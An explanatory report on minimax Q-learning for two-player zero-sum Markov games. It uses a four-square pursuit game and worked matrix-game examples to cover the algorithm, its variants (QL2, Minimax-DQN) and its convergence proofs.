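# Minimax Q-learning in two-player zero-sum Markov games, compared with planning against a known opponent

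## Markov games and what one can know about an opponent

Minimax Q-learning is an algorithm that learns, from repeated play, how to act against an opponent whose interests are directly opposed to its own. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Littman introduced it in 1994 in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, because reinforcement learning theory at the time allowed for only one adaptive agent and treated all others as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Minimax Q-learning aims to do as well as possible against the toughest opponent it could meet. A rival approach assumes that the opponent's behaviour is known and plans the best reply to it, which gets more reward when the assumption is right but can lose heavily when it is wrong.

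Some of the evidence on choosing between the two approaches comes from pursuit-evasion problems. *Thompson Sampling for Pursuit-Evasion Problems* (Li, Meyer and colleagues, 2018) describes these as problems in which pursuers move through a space to locate an agent that is trying to evade them. A very small game of this kind is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

### A pursuit game on four squares

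A pursuer stands in the top left square of a two-by-two grid, and an evader in the bottom right. The other two squares are exits. At each step, both players simultaneously choose to move to a neighbouring square (not diagonally) or wait. If they end the step in the same square, the pursuer catches the evader and gets a reward of 1. If the evader ends the step alone in an exit, it escapes and the pursuer gets −1. Otherwise, the reward is 0 and play continues.

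If the evader never moves, the pursuer faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker in a fixed environment. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R. A state fully describes the current situation, which here means the squares the two players occupy. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

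The last part of the problem is the discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. The decision-maker tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. With γ = 2/3, a pursuer that goes east and then south catches the motionless evader on its second move, for a discounted reward of 2/3. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give two equivalent readings of γ, either as a weight on later rewards or with 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends after any given step. In both readings, γ is part of the problem and not a setting of the algorithm. In their example, a Mars rover can take a steep short cut to its base or a longer, safer road. The long road is optimal with γ = 0.95, and the short cut is optimal with γ = 0.5.

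In a Markov decision process, a policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state. Littman notes that such a policy always exists, and that at least one is stationary (it does not change over time) and deterministic (it always takes the same action in the same state). Against the motionless evader there are two such policies, since the pursuer can approach through either exit.

### When the evader can choose

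Once the evader makes its own choices, the model has to include them. A two-player zero-sum Markov game, also called a stochastic game, is a tuple (S, A, O, T, R, γ). O is the opponent's set of actions. T(s, a, o, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the player takes action a and the opponent takes o, and R(s, a, o) is the player's immediate reward. "Zero-sum" means that the opponent receives −R, so the model needs only one reward function. The player tries to make this reward large, and the opponent tries to make it small.

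A Markov game reduces to a Markov decision process if the opponent has only one action, and to a matrix game if there is only one state. A matrix game is a one-step game given by a table of payoffs with one entry for each pair of actions. *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) describes the general model as a merger of the two, in which each state is a matrix game and the joint action determines both the payoffs and which matrix game comes next.

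With an opponent present, "optimal" no longer has a clear meaning, because the best policy depends on what the opponent does. Against an evader that always runs north, the pursuer should go east, which takes it to the same exit and earns 1. Against an evader that always runs west, going east earns −1 and going south earns 1. No policy, random or not, can be the best against both, since it would have to go east for certain and south for certain. Bowling and Veloso make the same point with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. No strategy in that game, random or not, is best whatever the opponent does.

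The minimax criterion settles the matter by removing the choice of opponent. It scores each policy against the opponent that makes it look worst, and prefers the policy with the best such score. In Littman's words: "Behave so as to maximize your reward in the worst case." If U(π, σ) is the expected discounted reward when the player follows policy π and the opponent follows σ, a minimax policy is one that attains

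v = max over π of min over σ of U(π, σ).

The number v is the value of the game, the expected reward that a minimax policy guarantees against every opponent. Judging policies by this guarantee is a cautious choice. Littman acknowledges that it favours policies that can force a draw against anyone over riskier ones that win a lot against some opponents and lose a lot against others.

### Why the best policy may have to be random

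Rock-paper-scissors shows what the criterion demands when players move simultaneously. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Any deterministic policy has a worst-case payoff of −1, because an opponent can always play the action that beats it. Now let the player choose the three actions with probabilities p(rock), p(paper) and p(scissors), and ask for a score V that it can guarantee. Each opposing action imposes one condition:

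- against rock, p(paper) − p(scissors) ≥ V
- against paper, p(scissors) − p(rock) ≥ V
- against scissors, p(rock) − p(paper) ≥ V

The left-hand sides add up to zero, so V cannot exceed zero. If V is zero, the conditions require each of the three probabilities to be at least as large as the next, with the last at least as large as the first, so all three must be 1/3. For larger tables, a general technique called linear programming finds the largest V and the probabilities that achieve it.

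The same reasoning solves the four-square game, although some pairs of actions do not end it. If the evader waits while the pursuer moves into an exit, the other exit is open and the pursuer cannot reach it in one step, so the evader escapes on the next move. The pursuer then receives −1, which is worth −2/3 now because it comes one step later. If both wait, their positions do not change, and the pursuer's expected discounted return is 2/3 of v, the value we are solving for.

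| Pursuer's action | Evader goes north | Evader goes west | Evader waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1 | −1 | −2/3 |
| South | −1 | 1 | −2/3 |
| Wait | −1 | −1 | (2/3)v |

Suppose the pursuer waits with probability w and otherwise chooses between the two exits with equal probability. It earns −w on average against an evader that runs, and −(2/3)(1 − w) + (2/3)wv against one that waits. Waiting more lowers the payoff against a runner and raises it against a waiter, so the worst case is best when the two payoffs are equal, and both then equal the game's value v. Substituting v = −w gives w² − (5/2)w + 1 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is w = 1/2. The pursuer should therefore wait half the time and go east or south a quarter of the time each, which makes the game worth −1/2 to it. The evader can hold the pursuer to this value by waiting three quarters of the time and running for each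 exit with probability 1/8, because every action of the pursuer then earns exactly −1/2.

A player that follows a minimax policy need not keep it secret. Albrecht and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game it makes no difference which side announces its policy first. The evader may know that the pursuer waits half the time, but it must not know whether the pursuer will wait this turn. Littman attributes the need to choose moves at random to this uncertainty about the opponent's current move.

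When players take turns, the uncertainty about the opponent's current move disappears, and some deterministic policy does as well as the best random one. If the pursuer could see the evader's move before choosing its own, it could follow the evader to the exit. Turns need not alternate strictly. *Zero-sum turn games using QQ-learning* (2025) covers games in which one player may move several times in a row, and mentions pursuit problems where a cornered evader can no longer act.

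### Shapley's existence result

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, defined the model and proved that every such game has a value and that both players have stationary optimal policies, which depend only on the current state and not on the history. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in its entry *Stochastic game*, gives the conditions for this result: finitely many states and actions, and a non-zero probability that the game stops at every step. A discount factor below 1 has the same effect as the chance of stopping, so the result covers every discounted game of the form (S, A, O, T, R, γ) in which S, A and O are finite.

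Without discounting (γ = 1), the evader in the four-square game has no best policy, because waiting does not reduce its payoff. Suppose it runs with a small probability r at each step, choosing its exit by a fair coin, and takes the open exit whenever the pursuer commits itself. This limits the pursuer's payoff to at most −(1 − r), so a smaller positive r is always better for the evader. But at r = 0 the evader never runs, and a pursuer that also waits keeps it there forever. Littman gives a general reason for discounting, which is that in many undiscounted games it is best to postpone risky actions indefinitely. *Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982) proves that undiscounted games with finitely many states and actions still have a value when the players care about their long-run average payoff. The theorem guarantees strategies that come within any chosen margin of that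 value, but it does not guarantee an optimal policy.

### Best response, security level and exploitability

Comparing minimax play with play against a known opponent requires three more terms. A best response to an opponent's policy σ is a policy that earns the most against σ. The security level of a policy π is the least it can earn against any opponent, and its exploitability is the value of the game minus its security level. A minimax policy has zero exploitability.

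The following figures are for three pursuers at the start of the four-square game, with γ back at 2/3.

| Pursuer's policy | Reward if evader always runs north | Security level | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always east | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| East or south by a fair coin | 0 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| Minimax | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

"Always east" is the best response to an evader that always runs north, and it earns 1.5 more than the minimax policy against that evader. If the evader switches to running west, "always east" earns 0.5 less than the minimax policy. The minimax policy earns −1/2 in either case, so it is safe but doesn't take advantage of a predictable evader. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who mixes the three actions equally breaks even against everyone, including an opponent who plays rock every time.

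This weakness bothered people who wrote programs for chess and similar games, where minimax was long the dominant principle. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe how researchers recognised that real players have biases and limited powers of calculation, and that a program with knowledge of those limits could outperform minimax play.

### Location, goal and policy

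"Knowing the opponent" can mean at least three different things, and the case for or against minimax depends on which of them one has.

In a Markov game both players see the whole state at every step. The state includes the opponent's location, so the pursuer always knows which square the evader is in. In many real pursuits the pursuer lacks this information. Li and colleagues' pursuers, for example, have to find the evader first. Albrecht and colleagues treat games in which players have a limited view as a separate and harder model, where each player has to estimate the state from its past observations.

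The reward function defines the opponent's goal. In the four-square game, the evader wants to reach an exit. A classroom exercise by Milec (2023), in *GT*, is also a grid pursuit with simultaneous moves and full sight of the other player, but its evader is rewarded for staying free for a fixed number of steps. The right pursuit could therefore be quite different in the two games, even from identical positions. In general, a player may not know what the others want, but in a zero-sum game it can find the opponent's reward by changing the sign of its own.

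The tuple (S, A, O, T, R, γ) specifies the possible actions of the opponent, here the evader, and implies its goal, but does not include its policy, which is how it chooses among those actions. In this report, a known opponent is one whose policy is available to the planner. An opponent model is an estimate of that policy from data or prior knowledge. This definition is narrower than Albrecht and Stone's, under which a model may predict an agent's actions, goals or beliefs.

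Minimax assumes that the pursuer knows the evader's location and goal, but not its policy. The guarantee holds even if the assumption about the goal is wrong, because it covers every policy the evader could follow. An evader with a different goal therefore cannot push a minimax pursuer below −1/2, but the worst case is less relevant against such an evader, which may never bring it about.

Planning a best response requires knowing the opponent's policy, and knowing its location and goal is not enough. Suppose three evaders start in the same square and all want to get out, but one always runs north, one always runs west, and one tosses a coin. The best response is to go east against the first, south against the second, and either way against the third.

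Knowing the evader's goal and assuming that it is rational is not enough to work out its policy. Albrecht and colleagues mention that a player who knows another's reward function may be able to estimate that player's best response. But the evader's best response depends on what it expects the pursuer to do, which cannot be inferred from its goal. Even an evader that knew the minimax pursuer's policy exactly could rationally run north, run west or wait, because all three give it the same expected result.

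For this reason, work on pursuit planning treats the evader's policy as a separate input. In *Pursuit Planning with Spatial Action Abstraction*, by Hershkovich, Atzmon and colleagues, the evader is heading for a target destination, but the pursuer still relies on an external opponent-modelling tool for the probabilities of the plans the evader may select. Given a fixed policy for the evader, the pursuer no longer faces a game, because the evader is part of the environment, as a stationary evader is.

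## How minimax Q-learning works

Minimax Q-learning is a small modification of Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker. Littman's version also tracks the opponent's actions and chooses the policy that does best against the most damaging of them.

### From one decision-maker to two

In a Markov decision process, the Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The value V(s) of a state is its largest Q-value:

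Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over the next states s′

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

A decision-maker that has the Q-values can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. If it knows the transition function T and the reward function R, it can find the Q-values by value iteration, which starts from arbitrary guesses and repeatedly updates them by using the current guesses to compute the right-hand sides of the Bellman equations.

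Q-learning does without T and R. The learner takes action a in state s, receives a reward r, arrives in a state s′, and moves its estimate towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γV(s′))

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the new experience. Each next state s′ occurs with the probability given by T, so averaging over many visits replaces the sum over s′.

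Littman made two changes. The table now has an entry Q(s, a, o) for every pair of actions, where o is the opponent's action. And V(s) is no longer the largest entry, but the value of the matrix game that has these entries as payoffs:

Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α (r + γV(s′))

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o), summed over the player's actions a

Here π ranges over all probability distributions over the player's actions in state s. The minimum needs to cover only the opponent's individual actions because, for a fixed π, a random mixture of those actions gives the player a weighted average of their payoffs, which cannot be lower than the lowest payoff.

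Value iteration also works for Markov games, with the matrix-game value in place of the maximum. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes minimax Q-learning as the version of this calculation that replaces the expectation over next states with a sample.

### Solving the matrix game in one state

To find V(s) and the probabilities that achieve it, the learner solves a linear program like the one for rock-paper-scissors:

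- maximise V
- subject to Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o) ≥ V for every opposing action o
- with Σ π(a) = 1 and every π(a) ≥ 0

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Uther and Veloso, 2003) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The player has two moves and the opponent has three, and the opponent chooses without seeing the player's move. The entries are the player's Q-values.

| Opponent's reply | First move | Second move |
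|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 175 |
| B | 150 | 450 |
| C | 375 | 200 |

If the player chooses the first move with probability p, its expected payoff is 175 + 325p against A, 450 − 300p against B and 200 + 175p against C. Uther and Veloso draw these as three lines over the range of p from 0 to 1. The solution is the highest point that is not above any of the lines, which is where the lines for B and C cross. Setting 450 − 300p equal to 200 + 175p gives p = 10/19, or about 0.53, and a guaranteed expected payoff of about 292. The player would get about 346 against A, so a sensible opponent avoids that reply.

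No other choice of p guarantees more, because if the opponent plays B with probability 7/19 and C with probability 12/19, both of the player's moves earn 292 on average. Without randomising, the player could guarantee only 150 with the first move or 175 with the second.

### The algorithm step by step

Littman's 1994 version starts by setting every Q(s, a, o) and every V(s) to 1, giving all actions equal probability in every state, and setting α to 1. It then repeats the following steps:

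1. With probability *explor*, choose an action uniformly at random. Otherwise, draw one from the current policy π for state s.
2. Observe the opponent's action o, the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Update Q(s, a, o) with the rule above.
4. Solve the linear program for state s, and store the resulting probabilities and V(s).
5. Multiply α by *decay*, a number slightly below 1.

For his test game, a simplified form of soccer on a 4×5 grid, Littman set *explor* to 0.2 and *decay* to 0.9999954, which lowers α from 1 to 0.01 over a million steps. The first observations therefore replace the initial values almost completely, while late ones change the estimates only slightly.

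Suppose the learner is in the state of Uther and Veloso's example, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.2. It plays the first move, the opponent plays C, the reward is 0, and the next state has an estimated value of 250. The old entry for this pair of actions is 375, so the new one is

0.8 × 375 + 0.2 × (0 + 0.9 × 250) = 300 + 45 = 345.

The other five entries stay the same. Solving the linear program again lowers the value from 292 to about 281 and raises the probability of the first move from 0.53 to 0.56. The learner plays the first move more often after a disappointing result with it because reply C has become more dangerous and the first move is still the better one against C. The learner therefore needs more of it to balance its payoffs against B and C.

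The initial values matter more here than in ordinary Q-learning. Uther and Veloso started their tables at zero and found that the value of a goal spread very slowly to earlier states. When the learner first scores, it has seen its move succeed against only one reply. The entries for the other replies are still zero, so the state's guaranteed value is also zero. It stays at zero until the learner has seen the opponent fail with every possible reply. To remedy this, Uther and Veloso treated an untried entry as equal to the lowest value already observed for the same move, but never less than zero. They considered the algorithm of limited use without this change. Littman's starting value of 1, which is the reward for a goal, has a similar effect, because untried replies look harmless and the minimum tends to come from replies the learner has already met.

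### What the learner has to observe

Unlike ordinary Q-learning, minimax Q-learning requires the learner to observe the opponent's action at every step, as well as the state and the reward. In the four-square pursuit game, the learner can infer the evader's move from its new square. The learner also needs to know which actions are available to each side, but not the transition rule, the reward function or the opponent's policy.

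The values that the algorithm is designed to learn do not depend directly on the opponent's habits. If the opponent in the example always played A, the learner would estimate the entries for A very accurately, but the value of the state would still depend on the entries for B and C. The algorithm therefore learns to play against an ideal opponent, whoever it trains with, and does not learn to exploit weak ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as a sacrifice.

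The training opponent still determines which entries the learner can update. The learner can explore its own actions by choosing at random, but it can't control the opponent's. Uther and Veloso therefore expected minimax Q-learning to learn better against a random opponent, which tries every move, than against an optimal one that never makes some moves. However, play against a random opponent may rarely reach the situations that matter against a strong one.

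### Littman's retrospective

In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman says the idea for the algorithm came from "sumo", a video game designed by his mentor David Ackley. He wanted to apply reinforcement learning to the game, but realised that Q-learning could not produce the random behaviour that a good strategy needed, which led him to game theory.

According to the retrospective, Littman could not prove that the algorithm converges when he wrote the 1994 paper, and did so only later, with Csaba Szepesvári. He also learned that value iteration for Markov games dated from 1953, before anyone had defined Markov decision processes. He had thought of Markov games as a generalisation of Markov decision processes, but they were the older model.

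Littman also discusses two criticisms of the experiments, in which he trained each policy, froze it, and then tested it against new opponents. The first is that a player who keeps learning may not need a random policy, since it can adjust whenever it becomes predictable. Littman accepts that separating training from testing is awkward, but still thinks it reasonable to want a learning algorithm to produce a good fixed policy. He concedes more to the second criticism, which is that an uncooperative training opponent can keep the learner in a small part of the state space, and the learner may then play extremely poorly in the test.

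For this problem Littman prefers R-Max, a later algorithm that builds an approximate model of the game from experience. R-Max assumes the largest possible reward in states that the learner has not visited often enough, which leads the learner to explore them. The number of steps at which the learner plays badly has a polynomial bound. Minimax Q-learning does not need a model, but Littman calls the guarantees for R-Max "so much nicer". Overall, he is glad he wrote the paper, although its small experiments and lack of theoretical guarantees could make it look "somewhat naive".

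### Avoiding the linear program

At each step, ordinary Q-learning only finds the largest number in a list, while minimax Q-learning solves a linear program. Littman's training runs of a million steps therefore required a million linear programs for each learner. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) bounds the number of arithmetic operations needed for one state. With A actions for the player and B for the opponent, this number grows at most in proportion to (A + B)^1.5 × A² × log(1/δ), where δ is the error allowed in the solution. Doubling both A and B multiplies the bound by about eleven.

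In games with alternating turns, players do not need to randomize their moves, so the learner can replace the linear program with V(s) = max over a of min over o of Q(s, a, o), which takes only comparisons. Littman pointed out that most applications of reinforcement learning to zero-sum games at the time were to alternating-turn games, such as checkers and backgammon.

The same shortcut gives wrong answers when moves are simultaneous. In Uther and Veloso's example, it gives 175, which is the player's value if the opponent sees its move before replying. The true value is 292, and the player could guarantee 375 if it saw the opponent's move first. Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, warn against modelling simultaneous games as turn-based because doing so overestimates how well the side that moves last can do.

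For simultaneous moves, Frénay and Saerens, in *QL2, a Simple Reinforcement Learning Scheme for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, replace the linear program with a small adjustment to the policy at each step. QL2 stores a number θ(a) for every action in every state and converts these numbers into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b), summed over all the player's actions b

The learner updates Q(s, a, o) much as before, but takes the value of the next state to be the worst-case payoff of its *current* policy there. It then works out the expected payoff U(o) = Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o) against each reply, finds the set M of replies for which U(o) is lowest, and adjusts every θ(a):

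θ(a) ← θ(a) + β π(a) × (the average of Q(s, a, o) − U(o) over the replies o in M)

The update makes an action more likely if it earns more than the current policy against the opponent's most damaging reply. In the example, a player that starts with equal probabilities expects to earn 337.5 against A, 300 against B and 287.5 against C. C is therefore the most damaging reply. Against C, the first action earns 375 and the second earns 200, so the update makes the first action more likely. Once the probability of the first action passes 10/19, B becomes the most damaging reply and the update makes the first action less likely.

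Each action in each state has its own step size β. The learner increases β by 1% when two successive changes to θ(a) have the same sign and divides it by 1.1 when the signs differ, which damps the swings around the solution. In Frénay and Saerens's soccer experiments, QL2 matched the strength of minimax Q-learning and learned about as fast. But it is less robust because it needs a limit on the size of θ and can fail to converge if that limit is too high or too low.

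Littman suggested in 1994 that iterative methods might work well, because the linear program for a state changes only slowly during learning. Becker and Sunberg's results give this some support. Their program searches a tree of possible future positions and approximately solves a matrix game at each one by regret matching. An action's regret is the total extra payoff it would have given over the strategies used in earlier rounds. In each round, the player chooses actions with probability proportional to their positive regrets. The player's average strategy approaches a minimax strategy, and its error after T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

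Becker and Sunberg tested whether starting from the regrets of a previous, similar problem helps, compared with starting from zero. In a five-step pursuit game, exact regrets from an earlier solution reduced the average remaining error from 0.251 to 0.150 with the same number of new rounds. This still helped when the transferred regrets and strategies had errors of up to 0.1, but at 0.2 starting from zero worked better.

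### Neural networks in place of the table

Littman's soccer game has 760 possible states (380 arrangements of two players on 20 squares, with either player having the ball). With five actions per player, minimax Q-learning needs a table of 19,000 entries, compared with 3,800 for ordinary Q-learning. A table quickly becomes impractical for larger games.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes Minimax-DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network. It is based on the deep Q-network (DQN), which did the same for ordinary Q-learning. The network estimates Q(s, a, o) from the state and both players' actions, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states.

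The learner stores each observation (s, a, o, r, s′) in a replay memory. At every step it draws a random batch of past observations and calculates the target r + γV(s′) for each, solving a linear program to get V(s′). It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared difference between the targets and the network's estimates. Drawing observations at random reduces the dependence between consecutive samples, because that dependence can make training unstable. The targets come from a second copy of the network, the target network, which the learner updates only at intervals so that the targets don't shift with every adjustment.

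Minimax-DQN does not need a large table, but it still has to solve linear programs. A batch of 64 observations requires 64 of them, and choosing the next action requires one more.

Gautam, Mandal and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game*, try to reduce the number of updates needed. They change the target to

w(r + γV(s′)) + (1 − w)V(s),

where w = 1 gives the usual target, and a larger w, up to a limit that depends on the game, can speed up convergence. This changes the Q-values that the network learns but not the minimax policy, because multiplying all the payoffs in a matrix game by a positive number and adding a constant does not change which strategies are optimal.

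Gautam and colleagues tested the method on soccer and on a game in which a guard tries to intercept an invader before it reaches a door. In the soccer game with 121 states, the final training loss was 0.177 for the standard method, 0.021 with w = 1.2, and 0.356 with w = 2. These figures are weak evidence of better play, because the loss measures how closely the network fits its own targets, which depend on w, and not how much a strong opponent could win against the resulting policy.

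*DNQ* (2026) extends the approach to more than two players, who may also see only part of the game. One version solves a two-player zero-sum matrix game for each pair of players, then averages each player's strategies across that player's games. The averaged strategy does not have the minimax guarantee of the two-player game.

The turn-taking shortcut also works with neural networks. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a network by looking only one move ahead, with no linear program or tree search. Unlike minimax Q-learning, their method needs the rules of the game to work out the position each legal move leads to. They compared it with their own version of AlphaZero, which learns from self-play and runs a tree search before each move.

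On Connect Four and the board game Hex, played on a 7×7 board, the simpler method estimated position values more accurately than AlphaZero. In direct matches, scored from −1 to 1, it lost narrowly at Connect Four (−0.09) and won at Hex (0.38). It needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, while AlphaZero used 512. But on the larger games of Othello and 9×9 Go, it was weaker than MiniZero, an existing program that uses tree search. Replacing MiniZero's value estimates with the simpler method's made MiniZero stronger, so the simpler method's weakness seems to come from looking only one move ahead rather than from its learned values.

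## What is proved about convergence

Each update in minimax Q-learning moves one table entry towards a target that depends on other entries, which are also wrong early in training. The proof that the table nevertheless becomes correct relies on the fact that small errors in a matrix game's payoffs cannot cause a large error in its value.

### Why errors shrink

Take two payoff matrices, M and N, whose corresponding entries differ by at most ε. Write val(M) for the value of M, and let π be a minimax policy for M, so that π earns at least val(M) there against every opposing action. Now use the same π in N. Its expected payoff against each opposing action is a weighted average of entries, none of which is more than ε below its counterpart in M. So π guarantees at least val(M) − ε in N, and the best policy for N guarantees at least as much as π does:

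val(N) ≥ val(M) − ε

Exchanging M and N gives val(M) ≥ val(N) − ε, so the two values differ by at most ε. In the previous section's worked update, for example, one entry fell by 30, but the state's value fell by only about 11.

Shreyas and Vijesh (2024), in *A Multi-Step Minimax Q-Learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, apply this lemma to the operation H, which recalculates every entry of a table at once:

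(HQ)(s, a, o) = R(s, a, o) + γ Σ T(s, a, o, s′) val(Q(s′)), summed over the next states s′

Here Q(s′) is the matrix of entries for state s′. Suppose two tables Q and Q′ differ by at most ε in every entry. The rewards in HQ and HQ′ are identical. By the lemma, the values of each next state differ by at most ε, and so do the averages over next states. These averages are multiplied by γ, so HQ and HQ′ differ by at most γε in every entry. H is therefore a contraction, meaning that it always brings two tables closer by at least a fixed factor, and it leaves exactly one table unchanged. That table, Q*, holds the correct Q-values.

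Exact value iteration applies H repeatedly, and each sweep through the table multiplies the largest error by at most γ. After k sweeps, the error is at most γᵏ times its initial value. With γ = 0.9, it takes 44 sweeps to guarantee that the error falls to 1% of its initial value, because 0.9⁴³ is about 0.0108 and 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. With γ = 0.99, it takes 459 sweeps.

These are worst-case figures, and the estimates may converge much faster in a particular game. In the four-square pursuit game with γ = 2/3, solving the matrix game with an old estimate v in the "both wait" entry gives a new estimate of −2/(5 + 2v). Starting from 0, four sweeps give −0.400, −0.476, −0.494 and −0.499. The true value is −0.5, so the error is then below 1% of its initial size, which the general bound guarantees only after twelve sweeps.

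A similar argument limits how much a player can lose by using a slightly wrong table. Suppose every entry is within ε of Q*, and the player follows the minimax policy for that table. The table may understate the value of each state's matrix by up to ε and overstate the policy's payoffs by up to ε, so the player gives up at most 2ε in each state. This loss may recur at every step, so the player's exploitability is at most 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ = 0.9. The bound requires *every* entry to be accurate to within ε, including those for states that the player rarely sees in training.

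### From full sweeps to single observations

Minimax Q-learning learns from single observations instead of full sweeps. Each target is therefore noisy, because it depends on one random next state, and each step updates only one table entry, leaving the rest out of date. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) proves that the algorithm still converges to Q* with probability 1 under certain conditions.

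The proof uses stochastic approximation, the theory of solving equations from noisy measurements. If the learner already had the correct values of all next states, each entry would be a running average of noisy observations of one fixed number, and a theorem by Robbins and Monro shows that such averages converge to that number. In reality, the next-state values are wrong by at most some amount D. Because of the contraction, the running averages approach numbers that are within γD of the correct ones. Once all the entries have had enough updates, the largest error is close to γD, then γ²D, and so on.

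The theorem compares two weights in each update. The old estimate has weight 1 − α, and an error in the next-state values has weight at most γα. The proof requires the second weight to be at most γ times one minus the first. That limit is γ(1 − (1 − α)) = γα, so the condition is met. Outdated entries therefore do not prevent convergence when γ is below 1.

Only the lemma about matrix values in this argument is specific to the minimax rule. Littman and Szepesvári's theorem covers any rule for summarising the value of a state that never magnifies differences between its inputs, such as the maximum, minimum, mean or median. It does not cover Boltzmann-weighted averages, which can magnify differences because they weight actions exponentially by their values. The theorem also applies to learners that estimate T and R by counting what happens and then run value iteration on the estimates. These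 learners use their experience more efficiently but need more storage and computation.

Szepesvári and Littman (1999) later presented the theorem as a general tool in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. To prove that a learner that updates one entry at a time converges, it is enough to check that a simpler process that updates all entries together converges.

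### Learning rates that fall too fast

The theorem imposes two conditions on the learning rates α₁, α₂, α₃, … that the learner uses in successive updates of any one entry:

- Σ αₙ = ∞
- Σ αₙ² < ∞

After n updates, the initial value of the entry still has weight (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ). If no rate equals 1, this product goes to zero only when the rates have an infinite sum. Otherwise, the initial value always keeps some weight. The second condition limits noise, since each update adds variance proportional to αₙ². A constant learning rate satisfies the first condition but not the second, so the entry keeps fluctuating around its correct value. Setting αₙ = 1/n satisfies both and makes the entry the average of all its targets so far.

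Littman's 1994 schedule multiplies the learning rate by 0.9999954 at each step, so the rates form a geometric series that sums to 1/(1 − 0.9999954), or about 217,000. Because this sum is finite, the schedule fails the first condition and the theorem does not apply to it.

The soccer table has 19,000 entries, which share this total. If play were spread evenly, each entry's rates would add up to about 11 over an infinitely long run, enough to remove nearly all trace of its initial value. But after a million steps, the remaining rates add up to only about 2,200, or 0.12 per entry, so an average entry could close only about 11% of the gap to its target, no matter how long training continued. Entries that the learner first visits late in training would stay close to their initial values.

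The 1994 policies may still have been good, but the convergence proof is not evidence that they were. Littman stopped after a million steps, and a theorem about the limit gives no guarantee for a fixed number of steps, whatever the learning-rate schedule.

### Why the opponent has to explore

The learning-rate condition also requires the learner to update every entry infinitely often, because a finite number of rates cannot have an infinite sum. Every combination of state, own action and opposing action must therefore keep occurring. The learner controls only its own actions, so whether this happens also depends on the opponent.

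Suppose the pursuer in the four-square game trains against an evader that always runs north, and all entries start at 1, as in Littman's version. The three entries for north converge to their correct values, 1 for going east and −1 for going south or waiting. The six entries for the evader's other moves stay at 1. According to this table, going east guarantees a reward of 1, so the pursuer learns to always go east, but the true security level of that policy is −1.

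A minimax learner trained against a predictable partner can thus learn a best response to that partner and a value estimate far above what its policy guarantees, so the update rule alone does not make a policy safe.

One remedy is to train against another learner that also explores. If each player has five actions and chooses at random 20% of the time, every joint action has a probability of at least 0.04 × 0.04, or 1 in 625, on each visit to a state. Play must also keep returning to every state, which random actions do not ensure in every game.

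Shreyas and Vijesh make both requirements explicit in the proof for their own algorithm, multi-step minimax Q-learning. They assume that the training policies give every action a positive probability in every state, and that play keeps circulating among all the states. Their learner looks several steps ahead before each update. With two steps, its target is

r₁ + γ val(Q(s₁)) + γθ (r₂ + γ val(Q(s₂))),

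where s₁ and s₂ are the next two states, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards on the way to them, and θ is a weight between −1 and 1. The extra term partly counts the same future rewards twice, since val(Q(s₁)) already includes what happens after s₁. For this reason, θ has to fade to zero during training, fast enough that the products of θ's size and the learning rate have a finite sum.

Under these conditions, and the usual ones on learning rates, the algorithm converges to Q* with probability 1. Shreyas and Vijesh also prove that the estimates stay bounded if they start within the range of possible returns. Some earlier proofs had assumed boundedness. Their theorem shows that the algorithm still converges to Q* when it looks further ahead, but not that it learns faster.

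### Games without discounting

The contraction comes entirely from γ being less than 1. If γ = 1, the lemma on matrix values still holds, but it does not guarantee that a sweep reduces any of the errors.

In the simplest undiscounted case, a state returns to itself with reward 0 whatever the players do. Its true value is 0, but the equation for that value is V = V, which every number satisfies. If the learner's estimate starts at 1, it stays at 1, and the error can spread to the states that lead there.

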